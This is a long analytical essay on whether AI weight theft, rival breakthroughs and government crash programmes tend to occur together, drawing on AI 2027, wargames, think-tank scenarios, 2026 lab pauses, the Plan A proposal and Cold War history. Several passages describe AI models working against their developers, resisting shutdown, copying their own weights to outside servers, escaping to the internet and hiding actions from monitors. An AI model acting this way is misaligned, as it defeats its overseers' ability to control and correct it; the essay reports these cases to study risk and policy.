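The first of two good objections to applying the experiment like this is that no forecaster in the 1982 study gave contradictory answers, since each saw only one statement. Suppose an invasion of Poland was the only likely cause of a break, and few forecasters had thought of it. Those who read about it would then have understood the danger better, and the other group's estimate would have been too low. The two groups' estimates still couldn't both be right, but the story would have reminded forecasters of something they had overlooked, which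 is one of the main reasons for writing scenarios.

The second objection comes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* summarises his argument that many such biases disappear when the question is about frequencies. For instance, a scenario writer could ask a forecaster how many of a hundred possible versions of 2028 contain a crash programme, and how many contain both a theft and a crash programme. This wording makes it easier to see that the second group is part of the first. Collins thinks Gigerenzer is right about many of the weaknesses in Kahneman and Tversky's work, but has less sympathy for his wish to tear down their findings. Readers may judge a scenario's likelihood better if its writers ask them to count the futures in which it happens.

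People can commit the fallacy even when one event in a story does make another more likely. A Soviet invasion of Poland would have made a diplomatic break more likely, but the forecasters still got the probabilities wrong. Similarly, a theft could make a crash programme much more likely, and readers of a story containing both could still overestimate the chance of both happening. The experiment is a good reason to distrust the feeling that *AI 2027* is plausible, but it isn't evidence about whether a theft would alarm a government.

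### What the rules of a game reward

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the recurring storylines in *Intelligence Rising* next to the rules and game features that bear on each one. Their list helps a sceptic by showing how many of the familiar events the rules encourage. The table below gives the rules most relevant to the three shocks.

| Rule or feature | What it does in play | Effect on the shocks |
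|---|---|---|
| Secret research | Teams can hide their projects, so rivals have to hack to find out about them | More theft |
| Cyber power | It counts towards a state's victory, and grows with players' actions and research | More theft, especially late in the game |
| Public research | Any team can build on a published advance, and the facilitator can introduce one as an independent discovery | More sudden catching up |
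| Research capacity | Companies start with more of it than governments | More takeovers and partnerships |
| Extra checks on American nationalisation | A government may have to overcome Congress or a legal challenge | Fewer American takeovers |

The game makes stealing attractive largely regardless of the players' views about AI. A team doing secret research often wins or loses by its ability to hack its rivals or keep them out. A state that builds up cyber power to win the game can also use it to steal. The researchers describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, so a player has little reason to leave a rival's secrets alone.

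The designers also set the game up so that companies race ahead and create problems for states unless governments act early on regulation or foresight. The facilitators report that companies outpace governments in most games. This is partly a finding, because players could have avoided it, but different default settings might have produced more capable governments and fewer emergencies. A score for global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and typically falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mostly because of unresolved problems or hostile acts between the United States and China.

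The speed of progress is artificial too. In 2019 the designers made AI advance faster than their own median forecasts, partly to persuade players that progress might be faster than they expected, and partly because a shorter timescale kept the world's politics recognisable. A faster game pushes major events closer together.

But these choices don't make the game wrong. The designers found to their chagrin that the exaggerated pace was closer to reality than the careful forecast they had exaggerated. The espionage rules are also well justified, because states do steal technology and a game about an AI race would be worse without spying. A sceptic can fairly say that the rules produce a lot of the theft, but to show that they produce too much, the sceptic would need evidence from outside the game of how much theft to expect.

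Designers could test how much the rules matter by changing them. If the thefts continued when cyber power no longer counted towards victory, the players would probably be stealing for strategic reasons. If the thefts mostly stopped, the scoring would be the better explanation. Designers could test the breakthroughs in the same way, by running some games in which the facilitator never introduces a discovery.

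### Who runs the games and who plays them

The three facilitators acknowledge that, because they helped design the game as well as run it, they were "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they recruit new facilitators through their professional networks. Facilitators differed slightly in how they handled important questions, such as what happens when a state tries to nationalise a company.

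The players also came from a narrow group. Most groups heard about the game by word of mouth, and many were already interested in AI strategy and AI risk. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, seven elsewhere in Europe or in Singapore, and eight online. Five of the games were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

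As the researchers argue, this expertise makes the moves more realistic in some ways, but it also means that many players arrive knowing which events are supposed to happen in an AI race. Someone who has read several stories about stolen weights is likely to think of stealing weights. Many players, mostly from Europe and the United States, were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, and the facilitators don't know whether the more confident performances were also more accurate. The Chinese government in these games is largely a Western idea of it, so its decisions to steal a model or absorb a company are weak evidence of what officials in Beijing would do.

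The selection of players can't explain everything they did. A group worried about AI risk might be expected to slow down at the end of the game, but none of the teams that reached the last step did. Because this result goes against the players' known sympathies, it is more persuasive evidence than their readiness to steal.

The facilitator's rulings are another source of doubt. One person who had played both an AI Futures Project game lasting more than six hours and a similar game lasting an hour and a half had the same complaint about both. The player wanted to trust that the game would respond accurately to people's creative strategies, but felt that it depended on what the game master had time to decide on the spot. (The player also thought the short game had taught roughly as much as the long one.)

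Hurried rulings may favour familiar events. If a player tries to steal a model, the facilitator knows what success looks like and can move on quickly. If a player proposes that several countries insure one another against AI accidents, the facilitator has to invent the institution, work out who would join, and decide what it changes, all while other teams wait. The unusual plan could easily have no effect. The bias is plausible, but the complaint is one player's impression and doesn't show how often this happens.

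### Criticism of AI 2027 as a story

Similar doubts apply to *AI 2027*, whose authors control everything that happens. One critic, who went through the scenario at length in an online exchange, objected that its choices all support the same moral. In the critic's reading, only one American company really matters, and Chinese AI is always unsafe, while American AI at least has a chance of being safe. Concern about safety and concern about beating China therefore become the same concern, which the critic thought was too convenient to be a coincidence. In the slowdown ending, the President has most of the trailing American companies' computing power sold to OpenBrain, which the critic considered extremely good for the leading company.

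The critic also doubted individual steps in the sequence. Nobody can predict when a line of research will pay off, so the breakthroughs of March 2027 can only be guesses. The critic saw little evidence for the scenario's assumption that better coding models would greatly speed up AI research. (The critic first misread *AI 2027* as saying that OpenBrain would progress 50% faster than its competitors, when the figure compares OpenBrain with itself without AI help. The critic accepted the correction but still thought the figure too high.) The story also has AI replacing much white-collar work within months, while politics goes on much as before. A government facing mass unemployment might respond to a stolen model quite differently.

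The strongest objection concerns Agent-4, the model that works against OpenBrain. It has good network access and thinks far faster than the people overseeing it, yet it mainly tries to influence the training of its successor. The critic asked why it doesn't escape, earn money, bribe people or offer itself to another buyer. A defender replied that Agent-4 isn't idle, because a successor loyal to it would be enough to take over the world. That plan is reasonable, but the authors had to choose it over other possible plans.

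In the 2026 rerun, letting Agent-4 resist being switched off changed most of the shocks, which shows how much the sequence depends on this choice. This only partly supports the sceptics, because the change is also a claim about how such a system might behave. If that claim is right, the new sequence is better founded than the old one.

The critic also worried that the story encourages the race it warns against. Scott Alexander's rewrite had made it more exciting, and the critic thought the thriller about China overshadowed the argument about safety. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that its authors are not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope that what they depict won't happen, but readers may still take the story as advice.

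The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the columnist Ross Douthat in a 2025 interview that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, an earlier guest of Douthat's. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if China didn't pause too, Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

The critic took this as proof that the story had failed, since a reader in the White House had come away thinking about the race. Another participant found that uncharitable, and was encouraged that Vance hadn't dismissed a pause outright, given that American policymakers had treated new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade. Both interpretations fit what Vance said. The interview shows that the story reached someone who could act on it, but we would need to know what he thought about China before he read it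 to tell whether it changed his mind.

If stories like this do influence officials, the sequence could become more likely because people have read about it. A government that expects a theft to lead to a rival breakthrough might prepare an emergency programme and launch it at the first sign of a theft. The authors would then have helped to cause the sequence they described. If the government spent the money on security instead, the authors might have helped to prevent it.

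### Why multiplying the steps can mislead too

A sceptic might try to refute a long scenario by giving each step a probability and multiplying, but this method has a bad record, even though the arithmetic is correct. For example, ten steps at 70% each come to less than 3%.

In August 2015, the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky later used the forecast as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, which is breaking an outcome into enough stages to make it look almost impossible. Trump's win doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen.

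Forecasters can go wrong by estimating the chance of passing each stage without taking account of success at the earlier ones. A candidate who survives months of hostile scrutiny is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chances at the next stage should go up. If Trump had a 50% chance at the first stage and an 80% chance at each later stage once he had passed the one before (invented figures), his overall chance would have been about 16%, ten times the forecaster's estimate. Another mistake is to treat a stage as necessary when a candidate can win without passing it. Trump lost the first contest, in Iowa, and still won the nomination.

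Both mistakes are easy to make with AI scenarios. If spies have stolen a leading model, it is probable that AI is valuable, security is poor and relations between the great powers are bad, all of which should change the estimate for a crash programme. Many routes also lead to the same result, since a rival can catch up without a theft and a government can start a programme without either.

The conjunction fallacy and the multiple-stage fallacy don't contradict each other. A theft followed by a crash programme can't be more probable than a crash programme with or without a theft. But the chance of both can be much higher than the product of their separate chances if one makes the other more likely. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it, then add up the probabilities of the different routes.

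Critics of *AI 2027* are right that there is only a tiny chance that China passes up the first of OpenBrain's numbered models and then steals the second in February 2027. The authors, who call their story one of many possible futures, would presumably agree. The more interesting claim is that some theft, some rival's advance and some crash programme are likely to happen close together, which could be true even if all the details of the story are wrong.

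Concrete detail also helps the authors' side by making a scenario easier to criticise, though it doesn't make the scenario more likely to come true. A list of risks can include "weight theft" and "government takeover" without explaining how they fit together, but the writer of a dated story has to decide whether the government knows about the theft, whether the thief has enough chips, and whether the company's staff would accept a takeover. Readers can then find the least plausible step, as the critic did with Agent-4.

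### Scenarios built from combinations

Another way to limit the author's influence is to list the possible combinations of events before writing any stories. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tried this between August 2024 and April 2025. Its researchers narrowed 25 factors that could affect decisions about AI to nine yes-or-no questions. One was whether AI agents could speed up AI research at least threefold. Another was whether the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of its Chinese counterpart. A third was whether the American and Chinese governments had both launched big projects, such as investments of more than $10 billion or nationalisation, to outpace each other.

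Nine such questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The researchers discarded the combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types of scenario. Twenty outside experts then commented on the drafts. The researchers considered giving each scenario a probability but decided against it.

This method makes the author start from futures that no one would think of writing about, including dull ones. Unlike a single story, it also leaves a record of what the author threw out. But it relies heavily on judgement at the second stage. The researchers dropped every combination in which the two governments race each other without AI having sped up research, because they thought AI would probably not become a national security priority without such gains. That rule removes 128 of the 512 combinations, or a quarter. It also assumes that crash programmes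 follow leaps in capability, so the finished scenarios can't be used as evidence that they do.

The researchers dropped some other combinations because they thought these would be less useful. For example, powerful open-weight models appear only in futures where people misuse them on a large scale. The researchers say they left out the peaceful version because misuse matters more to policymakers, and "not because it is unlikely". This is a clear example of selection, and a reader who counted the scenarios would conclude that open models nearly always lead to disaster.

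The researchers left theft off their list of nine factors. They had considered whether companies' security was good enough to stop criminals and other non-state thieves, but classed it as an earlier cause of factors already on the list, partly because China could catch up quickly by stealing. They wanted the nine factors to be as independent as possible. That is sensible for covering a wide range of futures, but it means that the links between the shocks come from the researchers' own assumptions.

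The finished report, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, contains five scenarios with two endings each. One of them, "Arms race", has all three shocks:

- In 2026 the American government secretly brings three leading AI companies into a joint project. China finds out and merges its own companies' efforts.
- Chinese intelligence plans to steal the American models but waits for better ones, expecting only one chance. It succeeds in 2027 with the help of an insider.
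- By June 2027 China has caught up. The United States later retaliates with a cyberattack on the Chinese project.

Much of this is familiar from *AI 2027*, including the merged Chinese effort, the single chance to steal and the cyberattack. The two teams used different methods, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had not been in contact. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts who commented on the think tank's drafts, and its researchers exchanged ideas informally with the *AI 2027* project.

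The two stories also differ on causes. In "Arms race", the American project provokes the Chinese one, and both precede the theft. In *AI 2027*, China centralises because it is falling behind, and the United States has no comparable project at that point. People in contact with each other used the same events but connected them differently. This suggests that the events are nearly standard in the genre, while the connections between them are much less settled.

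The think tank's other scenarios include similar shocks under different assumptions. In one ending, a rival matches the leading company's breakthrough within four months, after other firms have hired away its researchers, and policymakers had barely noticed the original advance. In another scenario, an AI model called Nova copies its own weights onto rented servers and steals about $140,000. The public is frightened, and governments respond with a summit, shared safety research and eventually limits on new releases, but nobody starts a crash programme because of it. These outcomes are no better established than the arms race, since the researchers chose the set for its variety. But they show that a story about losing control of weights can plausibly lead to cooperation as easily as to a race.

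Outside comments also changed how the arms race ends. The researchers had first assumed that it would end in open conflict, but some of the experts thought a long, tense stand-off more likely. The published version therefore includes both endings. The early part of the story stayed the same, so an identical series of shocks now leads to either war or an uneasy truce.

The sceptics have the stronger argument about frequency, because the repeated appearance of the three shocks in stories and games is not good evidence of how often they would coincide. But the sceptics haven't shown that the shocks are independent, and the reasons for expecting a link, such as a government's fear of losing its lead, don't depend on any scenario. More scenarios from the same circle would add little. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to develop and run their own games so that people can compare the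 results. A game run by a team in Beijing or Delhi, with its own rules and advisers, would be a much better test, particularly if the team had never read *AI 2027*.

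## The case that one shock makes the next less likely

A shock can also make the next one less likely. A company that has lost one model may guard its next one better, a rival that has nearly caught up has less reason to steal, and people who have been frightened sometimes stop what they are doing. Statisticians call this negative dependence, and the usual sequence of theft, breakthrough and crash programme leaves it out.

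Negative dependence between shocks is easy to miss because positive dependence in other cases can cancel it out. Suppose a government normally has a 30% chance of starting a crash programme. After a theft, half of governments race, which raises their chance to 50%, and the other half negotiate, which lowers theirs to 10%. The average is still 30%, so thefts and crash programmes would look independent in the records, even though a theft changes the chance for every government.

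### Better security after a theft

In *AI 2027*, China steals only one model, partly because OpenBrain hardens its security after the theft by closing many of its datacentres' fast connections. At 10 kilobytes a second, a ten-terabyte model would take about 32 years to copy. That speed allows about 1,700 words of text a second, which is enough for a research team but far too little for a popular chatbot, so this defence works best for models that a company keeps in-house.

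A theft leads to tighter security only if someone notices it. Tighter security is also less effective against insiders, and in the rerun of *AI 2027* the insider is the model itself, which lets the hackers in. New security takes time to install, and a thief who expects it has a reason to try again immediately. A theft could therefore raise the chance of another for a few weeks before lowering it for much longer.

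In 2026 OpenAI hardened its systems mainly against its own models. Before the Hugging Face attack in July, it focused its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier training runs. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the wider monitoring system that followed, in which automated classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators.

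In September a research model still reached the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI then moved its frontier training into offline environments and had teams of AI agents try to break out, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, and the exercise also exposed one in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Earlier in the year, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes when they reported in October.

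So hardening does follow a scare, but OpenAI's first round of it did not prevent the next escape.

### Why a close rival has less reason to steal

A thief can gain no more than the leader's lead, so a smaller lead makes theft less worthwhile. Suppose an attempt has a 50% chance of success, and that retaliation would do the thief as much harm as losing two months' progress, whether or not the theft succeeds. The attempt is then worthwhile for a rival six months behind, which can expect to gain three months, but not for a rival three months behind, which can expect to gain only a month and a half.

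This reasoning is weaker when research is speeding up, because a shorter lead can then contain more progress to steal, as it does in OpenBrain's case. Copying has also continued in real life as the gap narrowed, if the American allegations about distillation are right. But distillation is cheap and the likely penalties are a blocked account or trade sanctions, so it can remain worthwhile when the gap is too small to justify breaking into a datacentre.

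A successful theft also reduces the thief's need for its own breakthrough, but not necessarily its need for a crash programme. Stolen weights are more useful to a state that has the chips to run them, so the thief might spend less on research and more on datacentres. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that whether China races will depend partly on how difficult it thinks catching up would be. If so, a theft that made catching up look easy could start a race. These arguments are about incentives, and very little evidence supports them.

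### The pauses of 2026

There is much better evidence that alarm can make developers stop. The table lists the main cases since July.

| Developer | What it stopped | Trigger | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence about Astra's hacking skill | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
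| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations, and riskier training environments | Unauthorised actions by Claude | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | The escape in September | Until 1 October |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Safety concerns among its researchers | No fixed end |
| Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next frontier model | No particular incident | At least six weeks, from November to January |

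Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, usually after pretraining, the first large stage of building it. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August. The second trigger, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, was preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* gives the date the largest run restarted.

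Anthropic's pause became public at the end of August. The company had said it wouldn't need to pause as long as its safety guardrails held (Mills and Sabin 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

The length of OpenAI's September pause depends on when the escape happened. The Press Trust of India dated the escape to 20 September, which would make the pause eleven days at most. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates it to 2 September, which would allow up to four weeks.

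Unlike its first delay, Anthropic's second was not prompted by an incident, according to the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company wanted more time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on more powerful models. Anthropic also says it fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. So a developer may harden its security before any known theft of its weights, which would make both a first and a second theft less likely.

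Amodei also introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic can use a new frontier model to help build the next one, though he had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to competition and to investors who want new models quickly. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, raising $81 billion, so it had a strong financial reason to continue developing models.

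These developers showed more restraint than the teams in *Intelligence Rising*, none of which accepted the offer to delay at the end of the game. But the comparison is slightly too favourable to the developers, because no company in 2026 was one step from winning. The alarms were also about the companies' own models, and a developer whose model keeps breaking into other people's systems gains something by stopping to repair it. A theft or a rival breakthrough is an alarm about somebody else, and a developer can't repair a rival's model by pausing its own work. The pauses are therefore good evidence of how companies react to accidents, but weaker evidence of how they would react to the other shocks.

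### Plan A

In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo and colleagues set out a form of restraint between states. Under their recommendation, called Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains the reasoning. A series of alarming models convinces Washington that it has lost control of events, but analysts warn that China will pull ahead if America slows down alone. The President therefore proposes joint rules, which work roughly as follows:

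- The two countries control the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed datacentres, which each side's auditors can inspect.
- Companies stop training new models while the countries set up inspections and negotiate. Training then resumes under "total research transparency", which means that companies publish their algorithms but not their weights.
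- In the mid-2030s, progress stops at about the level of the best human experts. AI systems at that level, in datacentres they can't leave, then spend years on alignment research.
- Each country builds its new datacentres where its rival could seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, the owner is supposed to destroy its computers before the other side gets them.

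Under Plan A, a rival's progress no longer prompts a hurried response. *Total research transparency would be nice* says neither country would have to worry about the other "cutting corners and racing ahead". A company could still make a breakthrough, but its competitors would soon have the same algorithm, so nobody would need to steal it. Weights would still be worth stealing, and the plan keeps them closed partly because a secret project could use them to build something much stronger. In the scenario's default forecast, superintelligence arrives only two months after an AI that outperforms the top experts.

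The plan's largest assumption is that the US government does what the plan recommends, which Kokotajlo acknowledged to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The scenario makes no such assumption about China, which cheats when it has a reason to. Alexander reports that the team expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a team member put the chance that such a project would reach top-expert level undetected before 2040 at about 10%. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says its members had different intuitions about this and remain quite uncertain.

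The plan may also depend on the order of the shocks. China has a reason to sign a treaty because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* infers that a treaty would be harder to reach if America had already lost its lead. If so, a theft or a Chinese breakthrough could prevent one. But Mowshowitz relays the opposite objection, that China might accept equality with America but never a deal that made American superiority permanent. If that is right, a Chinese breakthrough could make an agreement easier.

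The authors don't think Plan A is likely. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, put the odds of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports individual authors' estimates of 3–15%, and a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Multiplying the lowest and highest of these odds by the remaining 52% gives a chance of about 2% to 10% that the two countries reach such a deal and keep it in good order for a decade.

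### When restraint wins

The pauses of 2026 were short, and most were partial. Two weeks is about a thirteenth of a six-month lead, so a company with that lead can pause that long and keep most of it. That is enough time to fix a server but not to make a powerful model trustworthy, which Kokotajlo thinks will probably take more than a year. A company that pauses for two weeks after each accident may therefore prevent a repeat of that accident without much reducing the larger danger.

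Tighter security can also look like preparation for a race. Companies may need a government's help to keep out determined states, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a government aware of the stakes may seek more control over development. From abroad, a sealed datacentre with military guards looks much the same whether it is meant to stop thieves or hide a crash programme. Inspections would help distinguish the two, but they would also give a rival's experts access to the site.

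The most common objection to restraint is that a rival will speed up while the leader stops. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Kokotajlo answers that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing America slows China too. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. If half of China's progress depended on American work, a six-month American pause would shrink the lead by three months instead of six, but a leader only two months ahead would still fall behind.

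An agreement that fails could leave the world worse off than no agreement. Kokotajlo warns that if countries resumed racing after several years, they might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, so everything would happen faster. The shocks the deal had postponed could then arrive closer together. Plan A proposes destroying the new datacentres if the deal breaks down. Friedman objects that datacentres within a rival's reach tempt it to strike first in a crisis, and that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give either country a reason to stay in the deal.

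A leading developer is therefore most likely to hold back when it is worried about its own model, has a lead of several months, and has a rival that either depends on its work or lets inspectors check that it has stopped too. An accident at a company with a comfortable lead can meet most of these conditions, but a weight theft meets hardly any of them. After a theft, the developer is worried about the thief, its lead has just shrunk, and nobody can inspect a copy they can't find. It is more likely to improve its security than to pause.

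## How governments have answered rival breakthroughs and leaks

The best historical example of a cascade is the American decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, which President Harry Truman announced on 31 January 1950. The crash programme was a response to the first Soviet atomic test, which Truman had disclosed to the public four months earlier. The physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying for Moscow four days before the announcement, but Truman had almost certainly made up his mind before he heard about the theft.

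### From the Soviet test to the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and Truman announced it on 23 September. American physicists had been thinking about a hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super", since 1942. It was expected to be about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) points out that the Super became a major issue for American scientists only after the Soviet test, when some advisers proposed a crash programme.

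McGeorge Bundy, a former White House national security adviser, reconstructed the debate in a 1982 article in The New York Review of Books. The first recorded proposal came twelve days after Truman's announcement, from Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission. He wanted the country to commit, if necessary, as much talent and money to the Super as it had to the first atomic bombs. By mid-October, the physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez were campaigning for it too, as was Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's committee on atomic energy.

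The commission's scientific advisers, a committee under Robert Oppenheimer, disagreed. At the end of October, they all hoped that the world could avoid the weapon, and most wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi instead proposed a pledge that other countries would join, and thought existing instruments could probably detect a test by anyone who broke it. The five commissioners then split three to two against the weapon, and Truman referred the question to Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal.

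The supporters lobbied harder than the opponents. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* of 25 November, Strauss granted that the weapon was horrible to contemplate, but said the same of all war. McMahon sent the President a 5,000-word letter attacking those who opposed "an all-out 'crash' effort". The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for determined development but not a crash programme, and by 19 January Truman had decided that their position "made good sense". Newspapers had just begun writing about the weapon, and he wanted to act before a public debate forced him to. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* quotes his complaint that the military was "blitzing" him, but concludes that he had little doubt about the outcome.

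Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal met Truman for seven minutes on 31 January. According to Acheson's assistant, Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and when everyone nodded, he said there was no choice. Nobody in the room knew what Moscow had decided. Bundy thinks the Soviet government made its decision in the same months or earlier, apparently without hesitation, so neither country was simply reacting to the other's hydrogen bomb.

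Truman did not at first order a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In his letter to Lilienthal (Truman 1950), he told the Atomic Energy Commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible, and left the commission and the Defense Department to settle the scale and pace of the work. The project would cost $100–200 million, at least up to a test. In public he said only that work would continue. The same day he ordered a review of the country's whole strategy, which led to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a founding document of Cold War policy.

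### What Fuchs's confession changed

Fuchs had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1944 to 1946 as a member of the British team, and he signed his confession in London on 27 January. Historians disagree about when Truman found out. A blog post from Oxford University Press says he knew days before the final meeting. Galison and Bernstein date it to 1 February, the day after his announcement. The physicist Herbert York, who wrote a history of the debate, claimed that Truman's three advisers already knew on 31 January, but Galison and Bernstein found no evidence from the time for this and a good deal against it. Lilienthal wrote in his diary on 2 February that "the roof fell in today", which suggests that he had only just heard.

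Truman had accepted the Joint Chiefs' view eight days before Fuchs signed his confession, so the confession could have confirmed Truman's decision but is very unlikely to have caused it. Bundy adds that it would have mattered much more if the President had been leaning the other way.

The Fuchs case did influence Truman's next decision. On 10 March he secretly ordered preparations for producing the hydrogen bomb, before scientists had established that they could build one. Galison and Bernstein say that fears about what Fuchs had given away contributed to the order, along with a bleak new assessment of what atomic bombing could achieve in a war. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, also think the case "definitely influenced" it. Time's claim in *The Master Spy Who Failed* that the confession prompted an all-out programme therefore has some support if it refers to the March order, but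 not the January decision. The Korean War was a third shock, and it made the effect of the Fuchs case harder to isolate. In July, a month after the war began, the government asked the chemical company DuPont to build a new site for making plutonium and tritium, according to the Nuclear Museum.

Espionage helped the Soviet Union build its atomic bomb, a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. In 1949–50 the bomb started the American programme, and the discovery of the espionage then accelerated it. Every link in the causal view is present, but unlike in the usual story, the United States learned of the theft last.

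The alarm about Fuchs also rested on a mistake. He had attended a secret conference on the Super in 1946, and the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee said publicly that Fuchs had saved the Soviet programme perhaps a year or more. Hirsch and Mathews draw on a secret history written by the physicist Hans Bethe in 1952 to show that Fuchs's information was worse than useless, because Soviet scientists would have wasted their time if they had followed the stolen design. Within months of Truman's decision, new calculations showed that nearly every important assumption in the 1946 design was wrong. The bomb needed far more tritium than Teller had estimated, and making a kilogram of tritium meant giving up about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs.

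Bethe thought the Americans could have done these calculations before Truman decided. Instead, the government committed to a weapon before the science was finished, then sped up because it feared it had lost a secret design, which turned out not to work. Stanislaw Ulam and Teller came up with the successful design in 1951. Hirsch and Mathews suspect that fallout from the first test, in November 1952, gave Soviet scientists the essential clue, since it could have shown that the fuel had been highly compressed. If they are right, the crash programme itself caused the more damaging leak, though Soviet scientists later said they had bungled the analysis.

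Restraint had more support than Truman's decision suggests. Around the January announcement, Americans split 48% to 45% on whether to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb or first seek an agreement with Moscow. By March, after the Fuchs case became public, 68% wanted to seek international control first, although most of them expected this to fail. Even McMahon called for a spectacular new effort to avert an atomic war, according to a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists. Bundy regrets that nobody proposed a ban on thermonuclear tests to Truman, which he blames partly on secrecy, though he doesn't claim that Stalin would have accepted one.

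York argued that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still kept up. Bundy found this convincing technically but not politically, because no president could have escaped the blame if the Soviet Union had appeared to develop the weapon first.

### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, a rival breakthrough that involved no known theft. The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958 to fund ambitious military research, and President Dwight Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA in July.

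Much of this was reorganisation. The United States had announced its own satellite programme in 1955, and NASA took over an existing aeronautics agency with its staff and laboratories. The crash programme came in May 1961, when President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a Moon landing. That was more than three and a half years after Sputnik but only six weeks after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, so the apparent delay depends on which event historians treat as the trigger.

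### The stolen personnel records

In June 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen millions of federal employees' records. The stolen records included background investigations of about 21.5 million people, which contain private details that applicants for security clearances must reveal. American officials blamed China. Nobody could get the files back, as would also be the case with stolen model weights.

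On 25 September, less than four months after a huge theft became public, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to help its companies. Neither country had started a crash programme by then.

It is a weaker counter-example than it looks. The promise covered commercial secrets, so stealing a government's personnel records would not have broken it. The breach probably added urgency to a negotiation that already had other causes. The United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking in 2014, and was threatening sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese intrusions had been falling since mid-2014, a year before the breach became public. The promise also had no legal force, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China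 of breaking it.

### A leak, a breakthrough and two calls for a Manhattan Project

AI model weights have already leaked. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with selected researchers, someone posted the weights online. Two senators wrote to Meta in June to ask how the leak had happened. In July, Meta itself published the weights of the next version. LLaMA was well behind the best models, so Washington's calm response is weak evidence of what it would do if a rival stole the leading developer's newest model.

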